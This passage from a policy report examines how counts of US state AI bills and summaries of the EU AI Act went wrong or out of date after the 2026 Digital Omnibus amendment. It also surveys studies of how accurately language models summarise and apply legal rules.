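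| Hayden, laws of 2023–2025 | AI-related laws, except those on driverless cars | Not counted | 276, of which 33 have rules specifically for developers or deployers |

The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) leaves out bills that mention AI only in passing, changes to criminal law, and subjects such as elections, housing and public education. Its total is therefore less than a fifth of MultiState's. The Forum's own documents are hard to reconcile. According to the full report, most of the enacted bills concerned government use of AI or state investment, but according to a footnote in the web summary, the count of 20 excludes measures that deal only with government use.

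MultiState counted 1,136 state AI bills, of which 136 became law. Hayden (2026) made these figures better known in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a memo for the Institute for Family Studies. MultiState later included the last bills of the year, which raised the totals to 1,208 bills and 144 laws in its *2025 State of State AI Policy*. About 12% of the bills became law in both counts, though MultiState's November report gives the share as 10%. MultiState also counts New York's paired Assembly and Senate bills separately when legislators introduce them but as one law when they pass, which makes the number of proposals look larger and the success rate lower.

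Hayden wanted to show that the danger of a "patchwork" of state laws was exaggerated, but his memo overstates how many of them regulate AI companies, which works against his argument. He writes that 26 laws "directly regulated AI companies", but the number must be smaller because MultiState's category also includes laws for businesses that merely use AI. Its list includes rules for health insurers, a food delivery law, and a Nevada law that stops public utilities from letting AI make the final decision to cut off service in an emergency.

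The total was still in use in March 2026. According to Hayden, White House AI adviser David Sacks cited "1,200" AI bills introduced that year. That figure is much closer to MultiState's total for 2025 than to the roughly 800 bills NCSL had counted by 20 March 2026. Sacks may have been using another tracker, but a reporter should have asked which tracker and year the figure came from.

A national total also doesn't show how widely states differ. AEI's *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later* reports that, in the five most common subject areas, New York considered 76 bills in 2025 and passed relatively few, while Texas considered 41 and enacted more than a quarter of them.

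Supporters of preemption have a reply that does not depend on the total number of bills. Frazier and Thierer argue that if even a handful of states passed laws like the RAISE Act, developers would need different auditors in different states, working to different standards. Andreessen Horowitz's *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* claims only that *some* of the 1,000 proposals would impose significant costs on companies in other states, and that start-ups would struggle most to absorb them. This argument is stronger than one based on the total, because a company that offers one model nationwide has to comply with a strict law in a large state no matter how many other bills fail.

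The RAISE Act gives the argument only partial support. The bill passed without the audit requirement that Frazier and Thierer described, although another state could still adopt one, and the 2026 amendment brought most of New York's text into line with California's. Some differences remain, such as the deadline for a developer to report a critical safety incident, which is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. Adler asked critics of state laws to point out specific contradictions like this one. Congress would learn more from them about the burden on companies than it does from the number of bills.

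## How summaries go out of date and how errors are caught

An accurate summary becomes wrong when legislators change the law, as happened to early accounts of the RAISE Act. Earlier summaries of the AI Act went out of date on 27 July 2026, when the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force. The amendment changed 36 articles and added six, according to Holistic AI, a company that manages an independent online edition of the Act.

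The European Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025, mainly because the technical standards that companies need to comply were late. Negotiators reached a political agreement on 7 May 2026, and the new law took effect six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to start. Anyone who summarised the Act between May and July had to describe a text that was still the law but would almost certainly change within weeks.

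### What changed and what did not

The table follows the amending regulation itself, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| Rule | Start date in the 2024 text | Start date now |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
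| Bans on AI that generates intimate images without consent, or child sexual abuse material | No such bans | 2 December 2026 |
| Telling people that they are talking to a chatbot, and labelling deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking AI-generated content so that software can detect it | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market before August |

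"The AI Act was delayed" is true only of the first two rows and a small part of the last. Holistic AI's *Digital Omnibus on AI* calls the phrase misleading, because a company that believed it could miss both the new bans and the marking deadline. The maker of an image generator, for instance, gained at most four months on one duty and came under two new bans. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a set of questions and answers from a Slovenian regulator, explains that the extra time for marking does not apply to the other transparency duties. The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL told its members not to read the amendment as a general slowdown in enforcement, since the AI Office's full powers began on 2 August 2026.

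The word "delayed" understates the change for some companies. The amendment narrowed the definition of a safety component, so AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as one, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. It also moved most of the rules for AI in machinery out of the AI Act and into the EU's machinery law. Providers and deployers must now "take measures to support" their staff's AI literacy, where the 2024 text required them to ensure it. Providers must still register a system that is exempted from the high-risk class, a duty that only Villegas Bravo mentioned, but they have to submit less information.

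Summaries of the new dates can also easily omit a condition. If a high-risk system is on the market before the rules start, they apply to it only once its design changes significantly. The same applies to later units of the same model, as long as one unit was sold in time. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The summary "High-risk systems must comply from December 2027" would therefore be wrong about a recruitment tool that a private employer has used unchanged since 2025.

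### Nine bans or ten

Before the amendment, summaries agreed that the Act banned eight practices. The European Commission now counts nine and Holistic AI counts ten. The regulation supports ten, because the amendment adds points (ba) and (bb) to the original eight bans, which are points (a) to (h) of Article 5(1). Point (ba) covers realistic intimate material showing an identifiable person who has not explicitly consented. Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material regardless of consent, and the only exception is a defence under national law, for example for police investigating a crime.

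The Commission's ninth item names both kinds of material, so its readers miss only the correct count. The Commission may have merged the two because they share a set of conditions, in a new paragraph 1a, which matter more than the count. A company may not sell a system whose purpose is to generate such material, or one that lacks reasonable safeguards and can foreseeably and repeatedly generate it without significant technical modification. A deployer breaks the law only if it uses a system to generate such material. Many summaries call the first new ban a ban on "nudification apps", which could lead the maker of a general image generator with poor safeguards to think the ban doesn't apply to it.

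### How publishers coped

The amendment made updating harder because it consists largely of editing instructions, such as to replace point (c) in the third paragraph of Article 113. A reader has to combine these with the 2024 text to see the current law. *AI Act as amended by Omnibus (Recast, original and redline)* is a merged version by someone who signs as Michael and who complained that the EU "takes ages, if ever" to publish its own. The law firm Osborne Clarke had a marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), ready by 30 July, with additions in green and deletions in red.

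Some publishers wrote new summaries, which is probably the cleanest solution. The law firm Orrick published *EU AI Act Update* (2026) two days after the amendment took effect. The Future of Privacy Forum reissued its one-page chart, *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), noting in the heading that it takes account of the Omnibus. The European Commission revised its *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and put asterisks beside three of the entries that the amendment had affected, so returning readers could quickly see most of the changes. They could easily miss that the deadline for member states to set up a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting for testing AI, had moved from 2 August 2026 in the May version to 2 August 2027, because that entry had no asterisk. In September the Commission's main page on the Act still stated that the transparency rules "will come into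 effect in August 2026".

In May 2026 the law firm Travers Smith added a note to the top of *The EU AI Act: what you need to know* (2024, updated 2025), warning readers that the briefing did not reflect the coming changes and directing them to a later one. The body kept the old dates, and in July it still gave 2 August 2026 as the key date for most businesses. The note was accurate and took little work to add, but it protects only people who read from the top. Someone who copied only the section on high-risk systems would have copied the wrong deadline without the warning.

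The Future of Life Institute flagged some of its outdated pages but not others. In late August 2026 its older AI Act Explorer still held the June 2024 text, but the version was clearly labelled and a banner led to a rebuilt edition. That edition includes the whole amendment, under the title *Digital Omnibus on AI*, with a three-sentence summary at the top and an address for reporting problems. The institute's *Implementation Timeline* (2024) still gave the old dates for high-risk systems on 23 August, with no warning, although the institute promises there to add any new dates that EU bodies announce. The only sign that the page was out of date was the line "Last updated: 1 August 2024". Elsewhere on the site, the institute had marked an old article on general-purpose models as outdated.

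When the Future of Life Institute updates a summary on its site, copies that others have made stay the same. In August 2026, the polytechnic in Bragança was still hosting the May 2024 version of the institute's high-level summary, which listed eight bans and gave no indication that the law had changed.

### New summaries, new errors

A recent date is no guarantee of accuracy. Several summaries of the amendment contain errors of their own:

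- The law firm Gornitzky, in *EU AI Omnibus Enters into Force* (2026), twice gives older systems until 2 December 2027 to start marking their output. The regulation gives them until 2 December 2026, so a client who relied on the briefing would plan to comply a year late.
- The Future of Privacy Forum's article *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 August 2026 as the original date for both groups of high-risk systems. For regulated products it was a year later, so the article makes their 12-month delay look like 24 months.
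- The law firm CMS, in *Digital omnibus on AI*, describes the Commission's proposal as the "final" version. Under the proposal, the high-risk rules would have started 6 or 12 months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. Legislators dropped this mechanism and made the latest dates the fixed ones. A reader of CMS would know the right dates but might expect the rules to arrive sooner.
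- The European Parliament's research service updated its *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (Marcelin) on 21 October 2026. The dates on which the rules apply are correct, but Marcelin has the Council and Parliament adopting the amendment on 29 May. According to a footnote in the regulation, Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council decided on 29 June. European Parliament (2026) records confirm the first date, and Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* confirms the second.

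Of the four errors, only Gornitzky's is likely to cost anyone money. All four were avoidable because the dates are in the regulation and its footnotes, though finding them means searching almost a hundred pages of editing instructions.

### Corrections in public

The older Explorer has a dated changelog of the Future of Life Institute's edits. In the first entry, from 15 February 2024, the institute recorded fixing an error in Recital 8a and credited Aleksandr Tiulkanov, who had explained the mistake publicly. On 26 February the institute added nine missing recitals and 11 missing articles, including Article 3, which contains the Act's definitions. Jones posted the high-level summary the next day. Later entries record the renumbering in April and the switches to Parliament's corrected text in May and to the official version in July.

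An outsider found at least one of these errors, but only because the text was public and easy to compare with other copies. The log also helps people who used the site early. For example, a student who took notes from the Explorer in mid-February 2024 can work out that they had no access to the definitions there. Few of the other publishers mentioned here offer anything similar. Most give a single "last updated" date, so a reader cannot tell whether the publisher corrected a comma or changed a deadline.

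The log's last entry is from 24 July 2024. All of its entries concern the text of the law, and none mentions the AI-generated summaries of individual articles that appear beside it.

### Summaries written by machines

In *Translating Legalese*, Ash and colleagues (2024) report an early survey experiment in which simplified AI summaries of court opinions helped people understand the main features of a ruling. But if a summary leaves out an exception, a reader can understand the summary perfectly and still get the rule wrong.

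Models seem to have trouble with exceptions. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested leading models on 225 scenarios under four sets of rules: two real British immigration requirements, an invented law on certifying spacecraft, and invented insurance terms. The models made no mistakes on 43 scenarios with fairly simple rules about proof of English, though with so few cases their true accuracy could be as low as about 92%. They failed when several conditions had to be met together and one "unless" was nested inside another.

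The AI Act's rule on profiling is an exception to the exception for Annex III systems that pose no significant risk. The institute's own high-level summary got this rule wrong, so people make this kind of mistake as well as models. *Confidently Wrong* tested models on applying rules to cases, not on summarising them, but a writer who cannot apply a rule correctly is unlikely to summarise it correctly.

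*Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026) found related problems when it had models restate legal provisions as structured rules. The results looked like competent legal work, but the models tended to overgeneralise and oversimplify, and did not reliably separate a general rule from its sub-rules. The evaluation was qualitative, so it shows which errors occur but not how often.

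*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) put models through the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. In the written test, every model scored zero for its use of legal provisions, even with access to a database of precedents. Some cited statutes that do not exist, and others applied real ones to irrelevant points. The examiners still rated the models' style and language as exceptionally good, and a busy official may mistake such fluent writing for careful work. The test used 2025 models and involved drafting judgments, so today's models may do considerably better on a plain summary.

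The test closest to a reporter's needs is part of *Thomson* (2026), which has models summarise 3,269 bills from the US Congress and 1,237 from California. A second AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, compares each summary with an existing one and grades it for accuracy, completeness, clarity, conciseness and invented content. The test is large, but if the existing summary leaves out an exception, a new summary with the same omission may lose no marks.

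None of these tests measured how often a current model drops a condition from a summary of an AI law, so it would be unfair to assume that the Explorer's article summaries are unreliable. Quoting them without reading the article itself would still be rash.

An AI model whose training data predates July 2026 may also repeat the AI Act's old deadlines unless it looks up the current text. Holistic AI has posted a notice on its site warning AI systems that most summaries in circulation describe the superseded law.

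### Checks for writers and readers

Six checks would have caught most of the errors described so far. Writers can apply all six, while readers can apply the first four and look for signs that the writer applied the other two.

| Check | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Name the version of the law and the date of the summary | Readers take the 2024 deadlines for current ones |
| Link each claim to its provision | A wrong date survives because nobody looks it up; Article 111(4) settles the marking deadline in one sentence |
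| Keep "if", "unless" and "presumed" | A conditional rule turns into a flat one, such as "high-risk systems must comply from December 2027" |
| State who bears the duty | A city council waits for its supplier to assess the effect on fundamental rights, when the council must do it |
| Publish corrections | People who relied on an earlier version never learn that it was wrong |
| Have a lawyer compare the summary with the text | A line reads well by itself but does not match the law, such as "always considered high-risk" |

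All six are custom, supported by errors like these rather than by experiments. The third has some indirect support. *Confidently Wrong* shows that stacked exceptions trip up models, and *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (2026), a study of Greek legislation, explains that phrases like "subject to" and "except where" matter because each adds a branch that the reader has to follow. But that study builds the idea into its formula for scoring a law's complexity and does not test it on readers. The experiments by Martínez and colleagues support plain wording, which is separate from accuracy. Researchers could run a direct test without much difficulty by giving two groups of officials the same outdated summary, one with a prominent version date and one without, and asking both what the law now requires.

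The sixth check depends more on the comparison than on the lawyer, since briefings from two law firms, Gornitzky and CMS, misstated the amendment.

Holistic AI's site shows what the first two checks can achieve. It links every provision to the official text, gives the date it last verified each one, and names the amending act wherever the law has changed. Its list of changes still contains mistakes. According to the list, the 2024 Act did not define "safety component", but Article 3(14) already did, and the amendment rewrites that definition. Holistic AI also states that "nothing already in force was rolled back", although the same page describes how the AI literacy duty, in force since February 2025, became softer. Because the list gives an article number for each change, a sceptical reader can find both mistakes in a few minutes.
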